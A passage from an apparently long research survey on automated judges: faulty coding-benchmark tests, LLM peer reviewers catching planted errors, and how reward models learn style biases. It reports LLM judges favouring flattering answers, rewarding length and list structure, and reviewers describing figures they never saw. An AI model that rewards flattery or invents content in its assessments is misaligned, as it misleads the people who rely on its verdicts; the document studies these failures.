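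The people who made the original repair also wrote those tests, which sometimes accept only that repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from a tool for checking Python code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a solution that fixes the fault with a function of any other name fails. In another task, the tests cover three faults, only one of which is in the description.

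At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious problems in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. In 35.5 per cent the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8 per cent they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. But at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16 per cent, are faulty.

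Bad tests distort measurements of judges as well as of programmers. If 100 programs fail their tests but 20 of them are correct, a perfect judge would pass those 20, and the tester would record a false acceptance rate of 20 per cent. Tests that miss faults cause the opposite error, because the tester records a false rejection when a judge correctly rejects an incomplete repair.

### AI agents as reviewers of the tests

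OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents and human engineers examined the same tasks, so the audit is also useful evidence about newer models as reviewers.

An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then investigated each one several times. They could search the project's code and run the tests, which the judges in the contest experiment couldn't do. A researcher reviewed the agents' summaries and made the final decisions, marking 200 tasks as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each task, and 249 were marked as broken based on their reviews.

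The engineers and the agent-based review disagreed most about tests that check too little, which can let an incomplete repair pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agent-based review in 4.1 per cent. An agent can find an over-strict test by running a valid solution and seeing it fail. A missing check causes no such failure, so the reviewer has to think of what should be there. Missing checks resemble the deleted passages that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's psychology papers.

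The comparison is imperfect because the engineers could consult the agents' analysis after forming their own view, and they may have been too quick to call tasks broken. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so nobody knows how many faults both would have missed. The audit also didn't vary names or comments, so it can't show whether newer models still pass more programs labelled "correct code". Repeating the six alterations on current models would take little work, because the correct verdicts are already available from the contest.

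### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Even good tests cover only part of what a software team wants. The maintainers who decide whether to merge a change into an open-source project also care whether others will be able to understand and modify the code.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 changes that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. They rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others for correctness errors that the tests had missed, such as failing to fix the bug or breaking something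 else.

METR needed this adjustment because the maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so 34 per cent becomes 50 per cent. The models had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, so the result is better evidence of what passing the tests means than of what the models could achieve.

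METR found little sign of tests rejecting good work. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 tasks and found a valid change in only one of them. The audits by METR and OpenAI measured different things, so this result can be consistent with OpenAI's 59.4 per cent. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a valid solution, in tasks chosen because a model kept failing them. METR's maintainers looked at specific failed changes, and a change can be wrong even if the test is unfair. METR's figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 27 tasks in three projects.

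FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, uses the maintainer's decision as its standard. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how maintainers wrote the marking criteria for tasks from their own projects. Some criteria are blockers, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. In one task, the model had to route all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, but the change failed a blocker because, if somebody later altered where the function sends its output, the first line would go to the new place and the rest would not.

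By the definitions used here, that program is correct and the objection is to its quality. Readability is a legitimate criterion on FrontierCode, so rejecting a program for its 24-letter random names would be a sound decision there but a mistake on the contest problems. Anyone testing a code judge needs to establish whether it is judging correctness or quality before counting its errors.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria than the previous version, including for security repairs. At its launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent, down from 54.6 per cent on that version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 per cent, down from 53.3 per cent. These weighted scores measure how well the models write code, not how often their code is accepted or how well they review code.

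FrontierCode also relies partly on learned judges. Ordinary tests check behaviour where possible, but Lu and colleagues use a language model to grade qualities such as readability. Another model rewrites some tests to fit the names in a submitted solution, which deals with the "get_annotation" problem but could accidentally weaken a test. To find such gaps, each task's writer tries to get a deliberately bad solution to pass, and also writes a valid alternative to check that the criteria accept it. Even so, an LLM judge may agree with the readability grades only because it shares the grading model's preferences.

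Human reviewers also differ in taste, as the 68 per cent figure suggests. If a tester combines several reviewers' opinions into one label, a judge can look poor because the reviewers were divided. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) propose sorting items by how far the human raters agreed. Within each group, the tester compares the judge with a human rater whose rating is left out of the label. On divided cases, a judge can only be expected to do as well as that person. If it does worse on cases where the raters were unanimous, it has a fault that differences in taste don't explain.

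## Automated peer review of research papers

Most research papers can't be tested by running them, as programs can, so journals and conferences ask experts to read them and look for mistakes. In experiments, expert reviewers missed most of the errors planted in papers, so an automated reviewer could be unreliable and still catch more errors than a typical human reviewer.

### What human reviewers catch

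In one experiment, researchers added nine major errors to each of three reports of randomised medical trials and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors. The average varied little between the three reports, from about 2.6 to 3.0, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one error or none, as *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* notes.

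Reviewers are also poor at noticing what a report leaves out. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* describes a study in which reviewers of trial reports missed more omissions than they detected. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites research in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies.

These figures describe individual reviewers, and journals usually consult more than one. If three reviewers each catch 30 per cent of the errors, and their misses are independent, together they catch about 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³). They will catch fewer if they tend to notice the same obvious errors.

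Style seems to affect human reviewers too, though the evidence is thin. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which abstracts with the same scientific content got lower ratings in non-native-like English than in native-like English. The results were preliminary, and the experiment covered only abstracts because the researchers had to rewrite them by hand. Another experiment, which simulated peer review, found a modest association between writing style and recommendations to publish.

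### Good writing as a sign of good research

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing still indicates the quality of research now that many authors write with language models. They measured the complexity of the writing in preprints by sentence and word length, then checked which of those posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

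More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of LLM use, but with a lower chance among papers that showed signs of it. Review scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, followed the same pattern.

Readers may take complex prose as a sign of expertise. Complexity is a surface quality like fluency, but it differs somewhat because long words and sentences can make a paper harder to read. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM-generated language often disguises weak research. But reviewers may instead recognise such prose and mark it down regardless of the research. The study can't separate the two explanations, because it measures quality only through reviewers' decisions and scores. It also misses authors who edit the model's text heavily.

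*Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) compares human and AI reviews of 32,638 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025. The human reviews date from each year's conference. The AI reviews all date from early 2025 and come from one family of models with one prompt, so the AI reviewer's standard stayed fixed across submission years.

For each year, Zheng estimated how scores varied with the amount of long, non-technical vocabulary in the abstract, controlling for jargon, abstract length and variation in sentence length. At the start of the period, one standard deviation more of this vocabulary was associated with a human score 0.142 standard deviations higher. By the end, the difference was −0.015. For the AI reviewer, the difference was 0.080 at the start and 0.082 at the end.

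Zheng infers that human reviewers stopped rewarding elaborate vocabulary once language models had made it easy to produce. But the findings of Kusumegi and colleagues suggest a different explanation. If elaborate abstracts now often belong to weaker papers, human reviewers could be marking those papers down for their content, with no change in their attitude to vocabulary. An AI reviewer that didn't notice the weaknesses would keep scoring the papers as before. Zheng's method would then be unreliable, because it assumes that changes in the papers push human and AI scores in the same direction.

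On either explanation, the AI reviewer kept giving slightly higher scores to papers with elaborate abstracts after human reviewers had stopped. But Zheng didn't rewrite any abstracts to see whether the scores changed, so the AI reviewer may have been responding to something else about those papers.

### Rewriting papers without changing the research

Most experiments on automated reviewers plant errors and leave the prose alone, but Macharla Vasu and colleagues changed only the prose. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted, in four ways. Two versions differed in how confident the wording was, and the other two in whether the English had features typical of native or non-native writers. Six LLM reviewers scored each version on its own, from 1 to 10, and the researchers set the threshold for acceptance at 4.5.

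The table shows how confidence affected four of the reviewers. The papers missing from the second and third columns got the same score in both versions.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
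| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six reviewers favoured the confident versions. Some of the changed decisions must be due to chance, because the reviewers' scores, especially Gemini's, also varied when they reviewed the same text again. Chance should produce about as many changes in each direction, so the difference between the last two columns is a better measure of the bias. This difference is 18 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

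Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that LLM reviewers reward confident rhetoric, but a penalty for heavy hedging fits their results better. The original papers contained 1.5 hedges, such as "may" or "appears", per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the hedged ones. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. In further tests with three of the reviewers, adding hedges lowered the scores all three gave, but adding words that express certainty did not reliably raise them.

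Part of the penalty may also be deserved. In an example from the paper, the original text describes a method for rewriting papers "while preserving" their research content, and the hedged version changes this to "while seeking to preserve". This is a weaker claim, since the method may fail to preserve the content, and a reviewer could reasonably give it less credit. The hedged versions also scored lowest of the four on an automatic check of factual consistency.

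The difference between native and non-native English had no significant effect on any of the six reviewers' scores. When the researchers told three of the reviewers to give substantial weight to style, all three strongly preferred the native versions, so the rewrites differed enough for the models to detect. But Claude Opus 5 had instructions to keep every version grammatical, so the result doesn't show how these reviewers would treat a paper with the mistakes real learners make.

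Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident wording, and its scores for the original papers were the closest to human reviewers' scores. By the researchers' measure, it agreed with the human reviewers more closely than they agreed with one another. A conference that chose its automated reviewer by agreement with past human scores could therefore select the one most affected by tone.

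*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports a smaller test of polish. A language model rewrote human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, with instructions to keep content such as the results. With 40 per cent polishing, the average score from LLM reviewers rose from 5.69 to 5.94. *LLM-REVal* presents this only as a descriptive check. A quarter-point gain could matter to a paper near the threshold, but some of it may come from clearer explanations.

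Neither experiment planted errors, so neither shows whether a confident but unsound paper would beat a hedged but sound one.

### Breaking a paper's reasoning

Dycke and Gurevych changed both soundness and surface features, though in separate versions of each paper. They had GPT-4o-mini extract the chain from results to conclusions to findings in papers accepted at leading AI conferences, then break it at one of three points:

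- To damage a finding, the model turned a correlation into a cause, reversed cause and effect, or removed a condition. In one paper, a system that had outperformed certain earlier methods now outperformed "all existing models".
- To damage a conclusion, it added a result that the experiments didn't support. A 5 per cent gain in accuracy acquired "an even greater improvement of 7%".
- To damage a result, it weakened or reversed the evidence and left the conclusion in place. For example, it changed a consistency score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807.

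The surface edits switched sentences between active and passive voice, changed American spelling to British, introduced small language errors or disturbed the layout. In total, 133 papers yielded 931 altered versions, 391 with broken reasoning and 540 with surface edits.

Dycke and Gurevych tested 12 automated reviewers. Nine were general models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, given either a generic prompt or a conference's guidelines. One was a multi-agent system, and two were models trained on peer reviews. For each altered paper, the researchers compared the new review with the review of the original on three measures: the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive comments and the overall score.

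If a reviewer detected the flaws, its output should have changed more in response to broken reasoning than to surface edits. None of the 12 reviewers showed a statistically significant difference in that direction on any of the three measures.

The results also give little sign of fluency bias, since the average effect of the surface edits was close to zero for most reviewers. The reviews themselves changed a great deal, though, and only 27 to 57 per cent of the points in either the original review or the new one appeared in both. Dycke and Gurevych suggest that the models rely on superficial features. But a small change anywhere in a long input can lead a model to write a different text, and changes that raise scores as often as they lower them amount to instability rather than a preference for good prose.

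The artificial reviewer that always reported the flaw showed a significant effect of broken reasoning on every measure. Relative to the random variation in its reviews, the effect was 1.70, compared with 0.13 for the best real system. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the artificial reviewer only paraphrased an existing review and added the flaw, so its reviews varied much less than real ones. The result confirms that the method can detect a reviewer that catches every flaw, but doesn't show whether it can detect one that catches a fifth of them.

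Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, found that automated reviewers performed at about the same level. They used 115 papers from the same dataset, each with one planted flaw, and counted the flaw as caught if the review listed it as a weakness. The best existing system, which used a 397-billion-parameter model, caught 21 per cent. Two small models trained on examples of peer review caught 2 and 5 per cent.

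ProReviewer, which has only 8 billion parameters, caught 27 per cent of the planted flaws. It reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims to verify and questions to answer. For example, it can log a claim in the introduction that a method works across many domains, then mark the claim as weak after finding only one domain in the experiments. It sometimes logged a planted flaw but left it out of the final review, so a missing comment doesn't always mean that the model failed to detect the flaw.

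### Catch rates in newer tests

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave 165 ICLR 2026 submissions to two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B. For the error test, 55 of the papers contained 145 planted errors in total. The models caught 12.1 per cent of these errors with an ordinary reviewing prompt, and 22.2 per cent when the prompt also told them to check the paper's statements against its tables and figures.

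The models' scores did not separate good papers from bad ones any better. Human reviewers gave the clear rejects an average of 3.4 and the clear accepts 6.8. Without the papers' figures, both models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Alharbi had sorted the papers by their human scores, so the gap between the human averages was inevitable, but a useful reviewer should still have scored the best papers differently from the worst. Adding the figures raised the scores and lowered the catch rate.

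Newer models do much better. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8 per cent of the errors with a single prompt, and 71.6 per cent inside OpenAIReview, an open-source system from the University of Chicago, where most of the paper's authors work. OpenAIReview has the model examine one passage at a time, alongside the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the reviewed paper's definitions, equations and claims. This lets the model detect when a symbol no longer matches its definition several sections earlier. Six models, each working inside OpenAIReview, caught 83.3 per cent of the errors between them.

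Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether OpenAIReview could tell strong papers from weak ones, using citations, awards and review scores as rough guides to quality. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview made more comments on the weaker paper in 83 per cent of pairs. This is a better result than Alharbi's, but the weaker papers may have been less well written. Nguyen and colleagues didn't rewrite them, so the result can't show how much the number of comments depended on the research and how much on the prose.

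GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning caught 71 of the 100 errors in Litvak's ten psychology papers, more than any other system. All the systems together caught 93, and the remaining seven were all omissions, which human reviewers of medical trials also tend to miss. Running the same model three times found no new errors, so the gain from combining systems came from differences between them.

Catch rates were lower in FLAWS, a benchmark by Xi and colleagues of 713 papers with one planted error each. GPT 5 did best, finding 39.1 per cent of the errors when it could name up to ten suspicious passages, but its first choice was right only 9 per cent of the time.

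| Study | Reviewer | Task | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | Two open models | Ordinary review | 12.1% |
| Alharbi | The same models | Review with instruction to verify | 22.2% |
| Fang and colleagues | ProReviewer | Ordinary review | 27% |
| Xi and colleagues | GPT 5 | Name up to ten suspected errors | 39.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5, single prompt | List every issue | 59.8% |
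| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | Check each passage | 71.6% |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5, extended reasoning | Review the paper | 71% |

None of the studies in the table changed the style of the papers, so the misses are evidence of insensitivity to errors, not of fluency bias. The best detection rates are more than twice the rate of about 30 per cent for human reviewers on the medical trials. But the papers and errors were different, so the rates aren't directly comparable, and success at finding planted errors may not predict success at finding real ones.

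### Why the catch rates differ

Model strength accounts for much of the range. When Nguyen and colleagues gave six models the same prompt and the same papers, the catch rate ran from 14.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 59.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. Dycke and Gurevych's reviewers and Alharbi's two models are all older than GPT-5.5, and several are small.

But model strength can't be the whole explanation. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, existing systems running on Qwen3.5-397B caught only 15 to 21 per cent of the flaws. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, Qwen3.6-35B, a much smaller model from the next version of the same family, caught 31.4 per cent with a single prompt.

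One difference between those two tests is the reviewer's task. An ordinary review covers novelty, significance and clarity as well as soundness, and often lists only a few weaknesses, whereas Nguyen and colleagues asked for every issue the model could find. Xi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them, but did better when asked to look for errors.

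Alharbi's verification instruction supports the same conclusion, since it nearly doubled the catch rate without changing the models. However, the models were instructed to compare numbers in the abstract with the tables, and statements about figures with the images, which is where many of the planted errors were. A general instruction to be careful might help less.

Systems designed to report fewer problems also catch fewer errors. Reviewer3, a commercial tool that makes a few high-priority comments, caught 26.5 per cent of the errors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues and 30 per cent in Litvak's. A longer review might have included some of the errors it missed.

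Results also depend on how researchers decide whether a reviewer caught an error. Dycke and Gurevych looked for a change in the review as a whole, while the other studies looked for a comment about the planted error. A reviewer that always lists five weaknesses could replace a minor one with the planted error without changing the number of comments or the score, and a check for overall change would miss that it had caught the error.

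Looking for a matching comment has the opposite weakness. If a reviewer accuses almost every paper of overstating its findings, it may be credited with catching a planted overstatement, even though it would have made the same complaint about the original paper. Dycke and Gurevych's comparison with the original removes such catches. The true ability of these reviewers probably lies between the two kinds of result.

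Finally, some errors are much easier to find than others. Pixtral caught 67 per cent of Alharbi's invalid statistical claims without seeing the figures. These include calling a result significant despite a p-value of 0.08, which a reader can spot within one sentence. Neither model caught any of the reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Finding those errors requires comparing distant parts of the paper.

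Dycke and Gurevych argue that earlier studies found higher catch rates because many of the errors in those studies tested memory, such as a mistake in a well-known formula, whereas the errors in their own study test reasoning. The newer results don't fit that division neatly. GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview caught 85 per cent of errors in experimental design and 83 per cent of false claims, but only 47 per cent of small changes to equations and numbers. It also caught 70 per cent of errors in reasoning, but the four systems compared on that category scored exactly 10, 40, 60 and 70 per cent, which suggests that the category contained very few errors.

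Researchers also choose how hard to make their tests. Xi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 plant errors, then discarded any that the same model could find. In this last filtering step, GPT 5 found 726 of its 1,358 remaining errors (53 per cent). Litvak likewise replaced a first set of errors that the models found too easily. A score of 39 per cent on FLAWS is therefore not necessarily worse than 71 per cent on another test.

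### The cost of false alarms

A high catch rate is less useful if the real errors are hard to find among complaints about sound work. None of the studies with the highest catch rates measured how many of the reviewers' other comments were correct.

In Litvak's comparison, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning made 512 comments and caught 71 errors, or about seven comments per catch. Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 comments and caught 52 errors, or about four per catch. The other comments aren't necessarily wrong, since the papers had problems of their own, but somebody has to check them. Pooling all 11 systems raised the catch from 71 to 93 errors but produced 3,641 comments, about seven times as many as GPT-5.5 made alone, before anyone removed the duplicates.

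Nguyen and colleagues also released a public version of OpenAIReview, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and collected votes on its comments. Users approved of 407 comments and disapproved of 283. A language model sorted the disapproved comments by the likely reason. It classed 109 as false alarms, 49 as trivial and 43 as unreasonable demands for detail, but 63 as correct points that the author had dismissed. Users voted on only 2.5 per cent of the comments, and those who voted may not be typical, so we can't tell from these votes what share of all the comments were wrong.

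Fang and colleagues had people check 120 points from ProReviewer's reviews against its log and the papers. Of these, 84.2 per cent were supported by log entries that were faithful to the paper. The failures included numbers from the wrong row or column of a table, and explanations that were not in the paper. In Alharbi's experiment, half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway. Such comments can be as fluent and specific as accurate ones, so an editor can't tell them apart by how they read.

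False alarms also make the gain from Alharbi's verification instruction harder to interpret. The models may have become better at finding errors, or they may just have flagged more problems overall. Alharbi used the instruction only on papers with planted errors. Using it on the unaltered versions too would have shown how many of the extra flags were false.

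## How training teaches judges to reward fluency

Reward models can learn to give extra points for bullet lists, and LLM reviewers can learn to mark papers down for hedging, without developers telling them to. They pick up such habits from their training signals, the quantities that training tries to raise or lower. Most judges begin as ordinary language models, which learn to predict the next word. Developers then train them on human marks or preferences, on labels from other models, or with a reward for reaching the right verdict. Style can help a model do well on each of these signals.

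### Next-word prediction

For each word in a huge collection of documents, training lowers the loss

$$-\ln P(\text{next word} \mid \text{words so far})$$

The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the word that came next. Knowing facts lowers the loss, because a model that can divide 80 by 0.8 will better predict the end of the coat calculation. Knowing how people write also lowers it, and the loss doesn't show which kind of knowledge lowered it. If carefully edited documents are also more accurate on average, the model can learn that polish and accuracy go together.

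Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied what happens when a model learns an association that is often but not always right. They invented profiles of 20,000 people, with attributes such as birth city and employer, and trained small language models on half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with a probability the researchers set, and otherwise the attribute was random. As this link became stronger, the models' confidence became a worse guide to whether their answers were right. The models also recalled fewer facts and less often responded that they did not know, and those with a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

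Large models, including GPT-5, showed a similar pattern on real questions. When the names in a question and the model's answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, the model was more confident and repeated the answer more consistently, even when the answer was wrong.

These experiments tested models that answer questions, and the misleading cue was a name rather than a writing style, so they don't show that next-word prediction makes polished text seem true. But a judge that had learned the same wrong association would probably accept the wrong answer with confidence, and a user who rechecked only the verdicts it was unsure of would miss the mistake.

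### What the preference loss rewards

To train a reward model on preferences, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the reward model's scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. Training lowers the average of

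$$-\ln \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$$

over all the pairs. Suppose a rater chose the plain £100 answer to the coat question over the polished £96 one, but the model scores them 1 and 2. The model gave the rater's choice a probability of only 27 per cent, so the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the scores, the loss falls to 0.31.

The loss depends only on the two scores, so it is the same whether the model changed them because of the price, the length or the punctuation. Over many pairs, training favours the features that best predict the raters' choices, among those the model can detect.

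A model that can't check content can therefore still lower its loss by using style. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, a dataset behind many leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers was in list form, it was the chosen one 65.5 per cent of the time. Imagine a model that sees nothing else about the answers and gives structured ones $d$ extra points. Its average loss on these pairs is

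$$L(d) = -0.655 \ln \sigma(d) - 0.345 \ln(1 - \sigma(d))$$

This is lowest when $\sigma(d)$ equals 0.655, which means that

$$d = \ln\frac{0.655}{0.345} \approx 0.64$$

The loss falls from 0.693 with no bonus to 0.644 with this one. The model makes this small improvement without checking any claims. In pairs where only one answer contained jargon, that answer was also chosen 54.4 per cent of the time, which would teach the same model a bonus of about 0.18 for jargon.

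A model can learn to favour structure even if the raters ignored it. Suppose the raters always chose the right answer, and the structured answer happened to be right in 65.5 per cent of the pairs. A model that couldn't check the answers would learn the same bonus of 0.64, while one that could would rely on correctness, which predicts every choice, and give structure no bonus. The same labels can therefore produce a biased or an unbiased judge, depending on whether the model can check the answers. This would explain why style had the most influence on RM-Bench in mathematics and code, where the reward models were worst at finding errors.

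Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that standard training doesn't require a reward model to separate what makes an answer good from what merely accompanies good answers. Essay scorers fitted to human marks can learn to reward length for the same reason.

### How judges and people respond to five features

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj and colleagues, compares the preferences of judges and people on five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery, meaning excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write two answers to each, one with more of the feature and one with less, using the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues.

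Three people judged each pair. They were paid participants for four of the features, but three of the researchers judged vagueness because those questions required knowledge of language technology. The study tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection, and three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Depending on the feature, 14 to 28 per cent of individual human votes also went against the majority.

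The gap between models and people varied by feature. The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1 per cent of pairs, and people chose it in 33.7 per cent. The models chose the structured version in 89.5 per cent, but people liked it about as much. The models were nearly indifferent to jargon, choosing it in 47.5 per cent of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9 per cent. The LLM judges differed from people especially on flattery, which they preferred in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, compared with about half for people.

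These figures measure differences in taste, because the experiment had no right and wrong versions. Some of the features also go beyond fluency, since a vaguer or more flattering answer makes different claims. The longer versions sometimes added content too. In the paper's example, the short answer lists the benefits of exercise, and the long one also recommends at least 30 minutes a day.

### Amplifying the raters' taste or copying it

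Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training magnifies small tendencies in the data. Their main evidence is that, across the five features, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

However, the −0.12 comes from new raters who read the rewritten pairs, not from the labels the models learned from. The training labels slightly favoured jargon, whereas the new raters rejected it about four times out of five. A model that copied the training labels perfectly would therefore differ from the new raters on jargon most of the time, without having amplified any preference in the labels.

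Counting verdicts can also make a reward model seem to amplify the raters' preference when it has only copied it. The imaginary model with a bonus of 0.64 reproduces that preference exactly, because it gives the structured answer a 65.5 per cent chance of being chosen. But it also scores the structured answer higher every time, so counting its verdicts, as Bharadwaj and colleagues do, would show a preference of 100 per cent. The exaggeration matters in practice, because developers who use a reward model to pick the best of several answers also take the highest score. But it comes from how developers use the scores, and training needn't have added to it. A fairer test would turn each difference in score into a probability and compare that with the share of raters who made the same choice.

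Length is better evidence that the models did more than copy their training labels. It correlated about equally with those labels and with the new raters' choices, yet the reward models chose the longer version nearly twice as often as people did. Counting verdicts can exaggerate a preference but can't reverse it. The models may have preferred longer answers before they saw any labels, or they may have rewarded other things that GPT-4o added when it lengthened the answers. The study can't separate these explanations from amplification.

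Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer and kept the original label. The feature then appeared only in the rejected answer, so the model could lower its loss by rewarding it less. With 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

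| Feature | Change in disagreement, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly different from zero. Disagreement about structure may have risen because the models already favored lists about as much as people did, and training on the new pairs made them favor lists less. The experiment shows that a fairly small number of labels can change a model's preference, but not that the original labels created it.

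Efforts to remove a preference can also produce the opposite one. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compared wrong answers to school mathematics questions with right answers averaging either 171 or 477 words. An older reward model picked the right answer more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen the training data to discourage wordiness, penalised length instead, picking the right answer less often when it was long.

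### Ease of reading and judged truth

Human labels may reflect a preference for fluency because people partly judge a statement's truth by how easily they process it. The best-established evidence concerns repetition. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, by 0.37 standard deviations after a correction for the inflated results of small studies. A leading explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

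Unkelbach (2007) proposed in *Reversing the Truth Effect* that people learn this habit because statements that are easy to process are usually true. If so, different experience should teach them the opposite. Participants first judged statements whose truth was easy to assess, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and found out after each one whether they were right. The true statements were in pale, hard-to-read colours and the false ones in stronger colours. Participants then judged difficult statements without feedback, and they were more likely to call the pale ones true.

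In another of Unkelbach's experiments, participants who had learned to associate strong colours with falsehood later rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. They had apparently learned to treat ease of processing in general, not just strong colour, as a sign of falsehood.

People in these experiments behaved somewhat like a reward model. They weighted a cue as much as their experience seemed to justify, and changed the weight when their experience changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues did something similar with models by retraining them on examples in which a feature went with the worse answer.

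However, people may not apply what they learn about one kind of ease to another. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) describes a later experiment in which the test statements varied in both colour and repetition. Participants trained to distrust strong colours did so, but they still took repetition as a sign of truth. In the paper's own experiments, repeating a statement's content affected judgements of truth more than visual contrast did, while contrast had more effect on judgements of beauty.

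The evidence on visual contrast is also weaker than the evidence on repetition. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which people judged statements in black print on white to be true more often than chance, but not statements in yellow print. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but didn't rate them as truer. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with published ones, the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought.

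Repetition and print colour are also quite different from good grammar or a clear layout. The psychology makes it plausible that raters give too much credit to answers that read easily, especially when they can't check the content. To find out how much, researchers have to study people rating the kind of text that judges learn from.

### Annotators who miss confident errors

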